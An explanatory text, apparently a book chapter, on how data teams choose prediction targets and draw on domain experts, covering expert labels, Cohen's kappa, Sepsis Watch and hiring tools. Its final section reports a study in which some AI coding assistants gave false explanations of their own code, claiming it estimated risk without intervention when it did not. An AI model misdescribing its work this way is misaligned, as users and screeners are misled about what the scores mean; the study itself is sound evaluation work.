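People predict badly partly because they are inconsistent. Researchers fitted a formula to each Illinois judge's predictions of students' grades, then used it in place of the judge. The formulas had an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades, compared with 0.33 for the judges. But formulas with random weights did just as well (0.51), provided that each variable counted in the right direction. The judges' knowledge of those directions helped a good deal, but their knowledge of how much each variable mattered added nothing over random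 weights.

Experts can notice the details that matter and still combine them poorly, as a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, shows. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded what they saw and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the details they had recorded did predict survival.

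### What this means for choosing a target

The findings support asking experts which factors to consider and using a formula to combine them. They do not directly show that experts choose good targets, because every comparison took the outcome as given. The reason to consult experts about the target is that someone has to choose it, since it cannot be derived from the records.

The comparisons may also be a little unfair to the experts. Like judges deciding on bail, they may have had goals that the recorded outcome leaves out. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that such research typically assumes the outcome captures everything the decision is meant to achieve. Dawes replied to sceptics that anyone who expected other experts or other outcomes to change the result had already had 25 years to produce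 an example. His reply is strong about experts but weaker about outcomes, because sceptics can't produce an example using an outcome that was never recorded.

He also suggests what to do when there is no usable label. A university might want students who will have distinguished careers, which it could not measure for decades. Its staff can still name things that ought to go with such a career, put them on a common scale and add them up. The hospital could do the same with five signs of need chosen by its nurses. The score would depend entirely on which signs they chose. It would have no target variable, so a bad proxy could not distort it, but the data scientist could not calculate its accuracy either.

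### Labels that experts make

Labelling a case often involves the same combining step as forecasting, though it looks simpler. A radiologist who marks a scan "malignant" has combined everything she noticed, and the label records only her conclusion.

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital for eleven months as they evaluated five AI tools. The developers had reported high accuracy. A tool that estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray scored 0.989 on the same scale as the c statistic, and one that reads mammograms scored 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists scored. The managers, who were radiologists, then tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed them.

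They looked for the cause in the labels, which for three of the tools were radiologists' opinions. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that such labels record experts' conclusions ("know-what") but not the practices they use to reach a conclusion when the evidence is unclear ("know-how"). Radiologists compare a scan with earlier ones and consider the patient's history, whereas the breast ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images. In one developer's study, the radiologists who read mammograms didn't see earlier images either, because the developer wanted a like-for-like comparison with the tool. Skipping those images in practice would count as malpractice. Outperforming radiologists under those conditions is therefore weak evidence that a tool would outperform them at work.

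The hospital's own tests had a similar weakness. The hospital compared the bone-age tool with the average opinion of two of its radiologists, and a brain-tumour tool with outlines drawn by one senior colleague. When the managers projected one of these outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas and disagreed about how they would have drawn it. Both fields have several accepted standards, so a poor result could mean that the tool was wrong, that the hospital's label was wrong, or that two groups of experts had followed different standards.

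Three of the tools went forward anyway. The managers could tolerate mistakes in a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, since radiologists would still make every diagnosis. One manager thought the current way of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise managers to examine a tool's "ground truth", the labels its developers treated as correct, as well as its performance reports.

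Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object to the term itself. They argue that developers tend to treat an expert either as an oracle who is always right or as a sensor that records without interpreting. A popular practice dataset uses a field guide to label mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and counts those of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is a sensible precaution for people who might eat them, but researchers can no longer tell which of the mushrooms labelled poisonous are known to be so.

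One recommendation is to build several sets of labels for the same task and compare the results. In one project, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. With five broader types, accuracy rose to 92%. People choosing a landing site may need the finer distinctions, so the higher accuracy does not by itself make the broader labels better.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

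Sometimes the best available label comes from the people whom the experts are assessing. Black patients in the United States report more pain from osteoarthritis of the knee than other patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. The difference might come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or from something inside the knee that the grade misses. The standard Kellgren–Lawrence grade dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British populations.

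In 2021, researchers in computer science, economics and public health tested the second explanation. They trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using the pain that each patient reported as the label where earlier work had relied on the radiologist's grade. They then measured the racial gap in pain among 1,295 patients whom the network had not seen, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Comparison | Gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
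|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same score from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could predict pain only from what the image showed. This suggests that a good part of the unexplained pain came from the knee and that the expert measure was the faulty proxy.

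The network might instead have recognised patients' race and predicted more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. This is a serious possibility, since *Reading Race* (2021) found that a model could identify race from X-rays of limbs with a c statistic of 0.91. To check, the knee researchers looked within each racial group, and the network still predicted pain better than the grade did. Networks trained on diverse groups of patients also explained more of the racial gap, an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large group with no Black patients.

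If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows yet whether those operations would help, because the study did not follow patients through surgery. The researchers also could not identify which features of the knee the network's score reflected. Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well, since the network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain and the grade explained 10%.

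The researchers still used radiologists' judgement. To steer the network towards medically meaningful patterns, they trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, as well as the pain that patients reported. Reported pain is a good label only for some decisions. It suits deciding who needs relief, but patients would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that their answers would train a tool for rationing surgery.

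### What agreement between experts proves

Two radiologists could give every knee the same grade and both miss the cause of the pain. Researchers still commonly check expert labels by measuring agreement, partly because it is easy to calculate. For example, they might compare the decisions of two clinicians who read the same 100 records and judge whether each patient has a high need for care.

| | Clinician B: yes | Clinician B: no |
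|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Clinician A: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 records, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Each clinician says yes to 30% of patients. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so chance alone would produce 58% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

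κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa depends on how common the condition is. Suppose both clinicians said yes to two patients and no to 78, and each said yes to ten patients the other said no to. They would again agree on 80 patients, but kappa would be only 0.05, because two people who rarely say yes will agree on most patients by chance. A team should therefore report the full table as well as kappa.

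The table shows the minimum number of errors the clinicians made. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so the 20 disagreements contain 20 errors, or ten each on average. They can also both be wrong when they agree. Suppose 15 of the 60 patients whom both marked "no" are in high need but have thin records because they rarely see a doctor. Both clinicians would miss them for the same reason, and kappa would still be 0.52. A third clinician using the same records would probably not help, but visiting some of the patients at home would.

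Low agreement can have several causes. Högberg and colleagues note that the same radiologist can judge the same image differently on different days. The hospital could test for this by slipping some records back into the pile a few weeks later. If the clinicians are each consistent but disagree with one another, they may be answering different questions, such as who is ill now and who would benefit from the programme.

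### Ways to ask

The way a team questions experts affects what they can contribute. In a *case review*, experts go through real records and explain their judgements. This brings out reasons and missing facts that nobody thought to ask about, but it is slow and tiring. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks spent with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The team asked teaching experts to rate conversations one by one, but the task was so tedious that the developers took it over. Workshops held the experts' attention better, although some experts lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria for judging it, and one wanted to see the material beforehand.

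With *paired comparisons*, a nurse says which of two patients needs the programme more. Many people find this easier than giving a score, and it avoids the problem that one nurse's seven may be another's five. But 100 patients make 4,950 possible pairs, so the team has to sample them and use a statistical model to work out the ranking. Comparisons also give only an order, so they don't show whether either patient needs help.

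In the *Delphi* method, experts answer separately and anonymously, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior doctor to use rank to decide the outcome. The method suits questions of definition, such as which emergencies count as preventable, but would be far too cumbersome for labelling thousands of records. Opinions may converge because someone made a good argument or because people dislike standing out, so the organiser should keep the first-round answers.

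### Adjudicate, average or keep the disagreement

Suppose three of five nurses say that a patient has high need. A majority vote produces the label "yes", as it would if all five had agreed. Asking a senior nurse to settle disagreements also produces a single answer, and if she settles them all, the model learns her standard wherever opinions differ. An average of 0.6 preserves some of the doubt. But if two radiologists use different reference atlases and put a child's bone age at ten and twelve, the average of eleven may match neither atlas. Keeping all five nurses' labels lets the data scientist see which kinds of patient the nurses disagree about. Högberg and colleagues cite research that favours this over treating variation as noise.

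How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Adjudication works for slips, such as overlooking a test result, and averaging works for random inconsistency. If the nurses disagree about what "need" means, neither will help, and the question should go back to the people who set the programme's goal.

Guerdan and colleagues describe earlier interviews with data scientists. Some teams wrote full labelling rules before starting, others revised the rules as they went, and others improvised. Revising seems best while a term is still unclear, as long as the team relabels the early cases under the final rules.

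### Learning from consistent decisions

Most organisations cannot calculate kappa from their records, because only one person decided each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a way to estimate where experts would agree. It extends the idea of using experts' decisions as labels where they are consistent, and recorded outcomes elsewhere. In child welfare, for example, screeners might always send a social worker when a call concerns a family with a history of drug abuse, even though courts seldom remove the children. A model trained on removals would give those calls low scores.

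The method starts with a model that predicts staff decisions. It selects the cases where this model is nearly certain, say at least 95%, and estimates how far each prediction would move if one employee's past decisions counted for slightly more or less. If a prediction depends on only one or two people, the method ignores it. If many people's decisions move the prediction in the same direction, the method uses the staff's decision as the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this brings the labels closer to the construct, on average, if staff decisions in those cases match the construct more often than the recorded outcomes do.

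They tested it on emergency department records with 20 simulated triage experts. The proxy was hospital admission, but the true need for priority also covered older patients and those in severe pain, whom the simulated experts recognised well. A model trained on admissions had a c statistic of about 0.80, and one trained on the combined label reached 0.86. A model trained only on the experts' decisions did no better than 0.55, because the experts judged other patients poorly.

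The researchers then made the experts biased. When all 20 turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the combined label still scored 0.81, because those decisions were not uniform enough for the method to adopt them. When all 20 turned away every woman, the score fell to 0.60, far below the score of the model that did not use the experts' decisions. No test of the decisions alone can distinguish shared knowledge from shared prejudice. The researchers suggest checking how much the combined label changes each group's chance of selection. In the worst case, the gap between women's and men's chances moved by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the milder cases. But a large change may also be a correction, such as when a better label than cost brings more Black patients into a care programme.

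De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real calls to Allegheny County's hotline and found cases that screeners treated as high-risk but that the removal label did not reflect. The combined label made the model better at flagging these cases, which is an improvement only if the screeners were right.

### Who counts as an expert

Teams tend to look for the most senior people they can get. One manager in the radiology study said she would trust bone-age labels more from specialists who had read thousands of such X-rays than from newly trained college students. That is sensible for reading an X-ray, but it is less clear that seniority helps with other questions. Högberg and colleagues report that some developers also prefer labels from elite hospitals, whose patients and equipment may differ from those of the places that will use the model.

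Frontline staff know how records are made and what happens after a decision. This knowledge led Allegheny's screeners to object that their tool predicted the wrong thing. Patients know why they missed an appointment and how much a knee hurts. A bad target also harms them, which gives them a claim to help set the goal even if they know nothing about measurement. A cardiologist may be the best person to say whether a test shows heart failure, but that does not qualify her to decide alone whom a programme should serve.

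Critics say that participation in AI projects is often token, because organisations consult people after making the main choices or invite too few to matter. The chatbot project shows that something like this can happen despite good intentions. Its developers recruited and paid consultants, researchers and professors for their different views of good teaching advice. But in the workshops, the experts could not see how changing a criterion's wording altered the chatbot's scores, so they made mostly minor edits. The developers later rated the chatbot's answers themselves, confident that they had learned how the experts would judge them.

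Many of the experts found the work rewarding, though this was one team at one university. But one expert worried about giving the system "all my tips and tricks", and Szymanski and colleagues warn that experts can become invisible suppliers of data. They recommend telling experts in advance how a team will use their contributions and bringing them back for regular reviews.

Wider participation takes time, and the patients who can attend meetings are probably healthier and better off than those who can't. Two patient representatives cannot speak for 40,000 people. The hospital can reduce these problems by interviewing some patients at home and by asking narrow questions, such as what would have kept them out of an emergency department. It also has to ask early enough for the answers to affect the target. If the managers consult patients after signing a contract for a model that predicts cost,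 patients can still suggest changes to the invitation letter, but it is too late for them to influence who receives it.

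## Where experts take part, from planning to monitoring

Nurses, doctors and patients need a say early in a project. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton et al., 2000), a standard procedure for data projects published by a group of companies, begins with the client's goals. It divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment.

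In the first phase, the team writes down two sets of success criteria. Business criteria describe the result the client wants, such as a 10% better response to a mailing. Technical criteria describe what the model should achieve, such as a certain accuracy. If a business criterion is subjective, the team names the person who will judge it. Chapman and colleagues warn that a team that neglects this phase may spend a lot of effort "producing the right answers to the wrong questions". After modelling, the team returns to the business criteria and approves only models that meet them.

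This order is sensible, but the guide brings experts back rather late. The data mining engineer discusses the results with domain experts only after ranking the finished models on technical grounds.

### Eight stages

The table divides the work more finely and gives experts something to do at every stage. The specification sheet belongs to the first row.

| Stage | Question for the expert | Record to keep | Sign that the team skipped it |
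|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What would you do differently for someone with a high score? | The specification sheet, with the name of whoever will judge success | The only stated goal is an accuracy figure |
| Data collection | Who enters this information, and whom does it leave out? | The source of each field and its known gaps | Nobody can explain why values are missing |
| Label definition | Which of these 50 patients have the wrong label? | Every version of the definition, with reasons for each change | No expert has read any labelled cases |
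| Feature choice | Would you know this when you decide, and does it only show that staff were already worried? | Features kept and dropped, with reasons | The best predictor is a treatment for the condition |
| Evaluation | Does the model tell you anything you didn't know? | Results by subgroup, next to the criteria from scoping | Experts first see results in a final presentation |
| Trial use | What did you do about the last ten scores? | Scores, actions and overrides | Staff act on scores that nobody has checked on live data |
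| Monitoring | What has changed in how you treat or record patients? | Alerts, actions, outcomes and changes in practice | The team checks only that the software is running |
| Retirement | What would you lose if we switched it off? | The date, the reason and what replaces the score | Nobody has the authority to switch it off |

The scoping question matters even if it looks simple, as one sepsis alert shows. Clinicians had complained that the alert was redundant, so developers rebuilt it to warn earlier, but without settling what an early warning was for. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians liked the new version less and changed patients' care less often in response to it. The patients looked stable when the alert came, and the hospital had no established action for staff to take.

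A hospital that buys a finished model has no say in how the developer defined the label, but it can still carry out the later stages. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested a product that hundreds of American hospitals use. In 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems, the product's c statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it produced a great many alerts, most of them false. The study advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients and plan how staff will handle false alarms.

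Monitoring needs experts because decision dependency can make a helpful model appear to get worse. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's model correctly predicts that 60 of the 200 patients in the extra-care programme would have an emergency admission under usual care, and the programme prevents 20 of these admissions. The hospital would then record 40 admissions, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 30%. A data scientist who looked only at the records would conclude that the model overestimates risk. If she retrained the model on these records, it would rank these patients lower on next year's list because the programme had worked. The nurses can tell her whom they called and when, so she can allow for the programme's effect.

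CRISP-DM includes a plan for monitoring but has no phase for retiring a model. A team should decide during scoping what would lead it to stop using the model. The hospital could, for example, hide the scores from the nurses for one round of invitations and compare their choices with the model's list. If the nurses choose the same patients without the scores, the model is no longer worth maintaining.

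### Testing rough models with experts

Experts find it hard to criticise a specification that exists only as code, and data scientists are reluctant to rewrite the code after every meeting. To address both problems, Sivaraman and colleagues built Tempo, a program that lets a team quickly train a rough model, show it to experts and change it.

The data scientist describes a model in four parts: when it makes predictions, which cases to leave out, which features it uses and what it predicts. She writes each part in a query language designed for events that happen at irregular times. For example, this query counts the diagnoses a patient received in the 30 days before each visit:

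`count {Diagnosis} from #now - 30 days to #now at every {Visit}`

The same calculation takes many more lines in the languages data scientists normally use. In Tempo, a non-programmer can more or less read it, and changing 30 days to 90 means editing one number.

Experts can also judge the model by examining subgroups of cases. Tempo searches for simple rules that pick out subgroups, such as those where the outcome is unusually common or the model is often wrong. In one example, patients with more than 20 past admissions were over three times as likely as average to return to hospital. A doctor can remove or alter a condition in the rule and see at once how the group changes. Some of the many groups searched will differ only by chance, so Tempo finds the rules in one part of the data and reports the figures from another. It also shows a warning when a model with only five features performs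 at least 95% as well as the full one, because the predictions may then only reflect what experts already know.

Sivaraman and colleagues tried Tempo with three teams. One, a start-up with a browser extension for managing tabs, wanted to predict whether a user would return to a tab. The researchers used logs from about 500 people to train two models, one for returns after at least five minutes and one for returns after at least an hour. Both had a c statistic of around 0.7. A machine-learning specialist at the company had expected better, because a few websites account for most of people's visits. Returns to the same website did prove easier to predict than returns to a particular tab, and a model they trained for this during the meeting reached 0.83.

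The start-up's product manager was more interested in the time window. The five-minute model seemed to capture short-term habits, which were of little use to the product. The manager wanted to know which tabs were worth keeping open for later, so they changed the target to a return one to five hours later. The new model was about as accurate as the first two and closer to what the company needed.

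The second team worked in a large hospital system. Its model used records from roughly 14,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis to predict who would receive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, within the next eight hours. An expert in medical data noticed that in every subgroup with many positive predictions, the patients had already been given the drugs, so the predictions were of little use to their doctors. The expert excluded anyone given them in the previous eight hours. A colleague then excluded everyone who had ever had them, which made the model slightly more accurate.

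A clinician who looked at the revised model found most of its subgroups plausible, but doubted that a history of gout would persuade anyone to start treatment. The clinician suggested describing the subgroups in terms that doctors use, even if the model relied on other variables. The clinician also suggested making predictions when an important clinical sign changed, instead of at fixed times.

The third case was the least successful. Researchers in pharmacy and medical informatics wanted to predict which patients receiving health care at home would return to hospital within 30 days. They had records for 7,537 patients. Their first model used 23 of about 40 planned features and reached a c statistic of only 0.585. Tempo showed that a few features, including a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer, were enough to match the model's performance. A pharmacy expert said that such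 predictions would surprise nobody and proposed looking within each disease for causes that staff could prevent, such as patients not taking their medicines.

The expert had rejected the first model because it was useless to clinicians, so the team tried the expert's alternative for kidney disease. Only 1,849 patients qualified, and the c statistic fell to 0.51, barely better than guessing, which ruled out the alternative too.

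The discussion moved on to whether some patients should have gone to a nursing facility instead of home. A clinical pharmacist pointed out that insurers often determine where patients go, and suggested using the model to argue with insurers. The team wrote a new specification comparing the two destinations. This comparison risks unmeasured confounding, because patients who go to a nursing facility are probably frailer to begin with.

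The two pharmacy experts gave their views in meetings of about half an hour each, which is little time compared with the months a team could spend on a model that nobody wants. But Sivaraman and colleagues designed Tempo, did most of the initial data preparation themselves and had no comparison group. Their case studies show that experts can find faults in a rough model, but not that Tempo leads to better models in use. The home-care team had not found a workable target by the end of the study.

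### Developers who meant to do without experts

Some developers leave experts out on purpose, hoping that an algorithm will discover what experts have missed. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman followed one such team for two years as it built a hiring tool at a large international organisation. The developers wanted to get human resources experts "out the loop", but ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

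In Sivaraman and colleagues' account of the study, the developers presented variables that predicted success well but that the experts had never considered important. The experts replied that the model had learned from past hiring and that, if it left out the qualities they wanted in future staff, it might keep choosing the kind of people the organisation already had. The developers therefore added features that the experts had selected. Van den Broek and colleagues describe this as mutual learning, in which working on the system made both groups reconsider how they knew what they claimed to know.

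This was the tool whose suggestions hiring managers rarely followed. A team that consults one group of experts has not necessarily consulted the users.

van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, describe conflicts between experts, developers and users at a multinational they call MultiCo. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 trainee posts there. Applicants played computer games that were meant to measure their traits, and an algorithm scored how closely they resembled the company's top performers. The company had identified 40 such employees from their appraisal scores. The tool's target was thus similarity to people whom managers had already rated highly, and some managers complained that it would produce clones.

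The human resources team began with a fixed cut-off score to treat everyone alike. It soon made exceptions, because the team could require a score of 85% for a popular programme in Germany but not for a British one with fewer applicants. A sales manager was furious that he could not hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30%.

In spring 2019 the two teams behind the project compared results. Human assessors had rejected candidates whom the algorithm scored at 92%, and one person who received an offer would have fallen below the algorithm's current cut-off. The human resources manager asked whether the tool worked, and the analytics manager asked whether the human assessment did. Comparing the scores with the assessors' decisions could not answer either question. Later job performance would have been better evidence, although the company would see it only for the people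 it hired. If the teams had agreed in advance what would count as success, as CRISP-DM recommends, they would at least have known which evidence to collect.

### Sepsis Watch

Clinicians at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina took part in a sepsis project from the first proposal to daily use. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built Sepsis Watch, which estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis. Frontline clinicians proposed it in October 2015. Previous warning systems at the hospital had worn staff out with alarms and not improved patients' outcomes.

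Sepsis has no definitive test, so a group of clinicians chose the measurements, thresholds and time windows that would define a case. They kept the definition close to SEP-1, a federal quality measure of whether patients with sepsis receive a recommended bundle of tests and treatments within three and six hours. When the team applied the definition to past admissions, 68% of cases arose within 24 hours of arrival in the emergency department, and they decided to start there.

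Clinicians also decided who should receive the alerts. Emergency staff already received too many, so the team chose the hospital's rapid response nurses, who would check the list and telephone the emergency doctor. Patients moved to the treatment list only after a doctor had reviewed the case and agreed. Clinical leaders cared more about avoiding false alarms than about being able to interpret the model, reasoning that treatment is much the same whatever caused the sepsis.

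Their choice of features for the model is open to question because it includes antibiotics and a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Sendak and colleagues had found that such features make predictions more accurate. But the more a model relies on them, the more likely it is to flag patients whom doctors are already worried about.

Before Sepsis Watch launched in November 2018, it ran on live data for three months without guiding care. Clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases, each three days after its alert. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. After the launch, about 14 patients met the definition of sepsis on an average day, and about seven were at high risk.

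Staff kept changing the system after that. At first the rapid response nurses reported outstanding treatments to a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team found that the message needed to go straight to the bedside nurse, so they changed the procedure. The nurses had also started keeping notes on a paper form, so the developers added some of the form's functions to the next version of the software. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, nurses and emergency doctors sat on the committee that oversaw the six-month pilot.

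The results are harder to assess. Sendak and colleagues report no effects on patients. They give only figures from before the launch, when 50.9% of patients with sepsis received the antibiotics and both tests within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, says that the system improved treatment, but the figures it quotes are also from before the launch. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation states that the hospital has doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle, as reported to the federal government. This must be a different measure from the one in the 2020 paper, because doubling 50.9% would give more than 100%.

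The hospital planned to compare patients before and after the launch, and BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. Even a large improvement would be difficult to credit to the model, because the hospital had also trained its nurses, brought two departments into closer contact and sent staff weekly reports on their performance. Better compliance would not necessarily mean healthier patients either, since Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that very early antibiotics may not help them.

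Another sepsis model has better evidence on outcomes. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared care before and after two emergency departments introduced it. Compliance with the sepsis bundle rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. This suggests that a sepsis model can help, but the study had no randomised control group and did not test whether involving clinicians in the design made a difference.

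### Experts as suppliers of data

Duke's clinicians helped define the problem, but many projects ask experts only for data. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, a study of a medical AI start-up, describes a meeting where the chief executive summed up the plan as "we hire radiologists to annotate and we build". A colleague was unsure what the company would do with full-time radiologists. Earlier, a radiologist had explained that he recognised a suspicious nodule by comparing it with others he had seen over years of practice. The product team took this to mean that an algorithm could detect nodules by their edges.

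Mistakes in data are often discovered long after they would have been easy to correct. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and parts of Africa for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). They use the term *data cascade* for a series of harmful effects that begins with a problem in the data and grows as the project continues. 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one. A common cause was that developers had to make decisions about a field they did not know well, such as which records to discard or how to resolve conflicting labels.

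In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan found that developers often treated field workers as replaceable data collectors, even though the models were supposed to reproduce what those workers knew. Some developers described the workers as lazy or corrupt and tried to get better data through surveillance or game-like rewards. Developers who only monitor a health worker will not find out whether she left a field blank out of carelessness or because she found that the question makes no sense for half of her patients.

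### Time, money and authority

Involving experts throughout takes a lot of staff time. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of work for one full-time employee, without counting students and trainees who helped. In the month before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week just on building relationships between departments. Some of the software now supports other projects, so not all of those hours should be attributed to Sepsis Watch. Hospitals without Duke's technical staff might still need more resources.

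A smaller organisation can get part of the benefit with much less staff time. Two nurses who each attend six half-hour meetings spend six hours in total. Most of these meetings should take place before the team chooses a label. Managers should arrange cover for the nurses' shifts, or only those with spare time will come.

A lack of authority can be a harder problem than a lack of money. Developers in large companies often belong to a separate department and cannot order the experts to help them. At Duke, senior leaders supported the project, and clinicians who had helped to design the system recommended it to their colleagues. The developers tried not to appear to tell doctors how to do their jobs, and they avoided the term "artificial intelligence". These choices may have made the system easier to accept, but staff can better question a tool if they know what kind of tool it is.

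Experts may also lack the power to change anything. If a nurse thinks the label is wrong, but the data scientist has a deadline and the manager has promised results, the team can consult her and carry on as before. To prevent this, the hospital could require the lead nurse to approve the label definition and sign off again before launch, and require the team to answer any objection she makes in writing. This would slow the project down, and she could be mistaken, so someone with authority over both sides needs to settle disputes.

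### Whether early involvement works

There appears to be no controlled comparison of projects with and without early expert involvement. The evidence consists mainly of case studies, and the successful projects differ from the failed ones in many ways. Duke involved clinicians, but it also had committed leaders, skilled engineers and years to work on its system, and any of these might explain why staff adopted it. Failed projects are also less likely to be published. Sivaraman and colleagues found only four accounts of how teams had changed a predictive task over time, and they note that researchers have little incentive to publish specifications that did not work.

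The case studies are more convincing on a narrower point. In several of them, an expert found a fault that did not show up in the accuracy figures, such as a model that predicted treatment for patients already receiving it. Such a fault is clear without a trial, but a trial could show how often early meetings with experts catch these faults and whether the resulting models do more good. Researchers could give 40 teams the same records and practical goal, then randomly assign half to meet experts before choosing a target and half to meet them after building a model. Independent experts could then judge the targets without knowing which group each team was in. This would not measure benefits to patients, but it would be far cheaper than a trial in hospitals.

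### Official guidance

Regulators recommend involving experts throughout, despite the lack of trials. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. They build on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. The first principle is that manufacturers should understand a device's intended use and draw on expertise from several disciplines throughout its life. Others include testing under clinically relevant conditions, paying attention to how well people and the model perform together, and monitoring after release. The principles are not binding, but national regulators can build them into their own requirements.

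The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and covers every industry. Under its first version, from January 2023, organisations should include people with broad knowledge of the field when they establish what a system is for, and document that those people took part. They should also get domain experts' input on whether the system performs as intended once in use, and have a safe way to take it out of service. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An organisation that cites the framework in a contract should therefore specify the version.

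Both documents leave organisations to decide which experts to ask and what happens when an expert objects. A manufacturer could therefore hold one meeting with a cardiologist and describe its process as multidisciplinary. An auditor would learn more by asking for an example of a decision that changed because of what an expert said than by reading the minutes.

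## Letting an AI assistant choose the target

A team that didn't consult subject-matter experts used to need at least a data scientist to choose the target. Now it can ask an AI assistant to build the whole model. These assistants run on large language models and can write data-science code in minutes. If the request doesn't specify a target, the assistant chooses one, and the team may not notice that there was a choice to make.

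Zhang and Coston tested how well AI assistants handle decision dependency, the effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes. They chose this problem partly because, unlike a bad proxy, it has a definite remedy that a reader can look for in the code.

### Seven versions of the same request

Each request described a prediction problem, explained the columns of a dataset, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. In one setting, a child-welfare hotline decides whether to investigate a call, and the outcome is another referral within six months. In another, a health system enrols patients in a care programme, and the outcome is cost. In the third, an employment service offers job training, and the outcome is later earnings. In all three, staff want to know what would happen without the intervention, but the records include both people who received it and people who did not.

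The versions ranged from one with no guidance to one that spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure. Zhang and Coston sent each version 30 times per dataset to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, testing six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. This produced 9,240 responses, including those for two versions of the child-welfare data.

A response passed if its code trained only on people who had not received the intervention, weighted those people to represent everyone, or trained on everybody with the past decision as an extra feature and then set that feature to "no intervention" for every new case. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses against written criteria without running the code. One of the researchers scored a sample by hand and agreed with Claude's scores on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models.

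| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

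The 23% is an average across models that differed widely. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed in 24 of its 30 child-welfare responses and Fable 5.1 in seven, while the other three new models passed in only three of 90 combined. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because researchers have long used that dataset to study this problem, and the models may have been trained on their work. Models would not have that advantage with a county's own hotline records.

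The test without guidance is arguably too harsh, since the request was for a prediction of re-referral, most of the code produced one, and many of the explanations described the problem. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did nothing about it. The share was 40% in health and 14% in employment. Of the 86 child-welfare responses with this gap, 63 also included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk if there were no investigation. A careful reader could act on that warning, but someone in a hurry might just run the code, and the call screeners who later saw the scores would never see the warning.

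A few explanations were false. In one response, the assistant trained a model on both investigated and uninvestigated calls but said it ranked cases by their risk if nobody investigated. Misleading claims of this kind appeared in 8.1% of the older AI models' responses to plain-language requests, but in only two of the newer models' 1,350.

### What the plain description supplies

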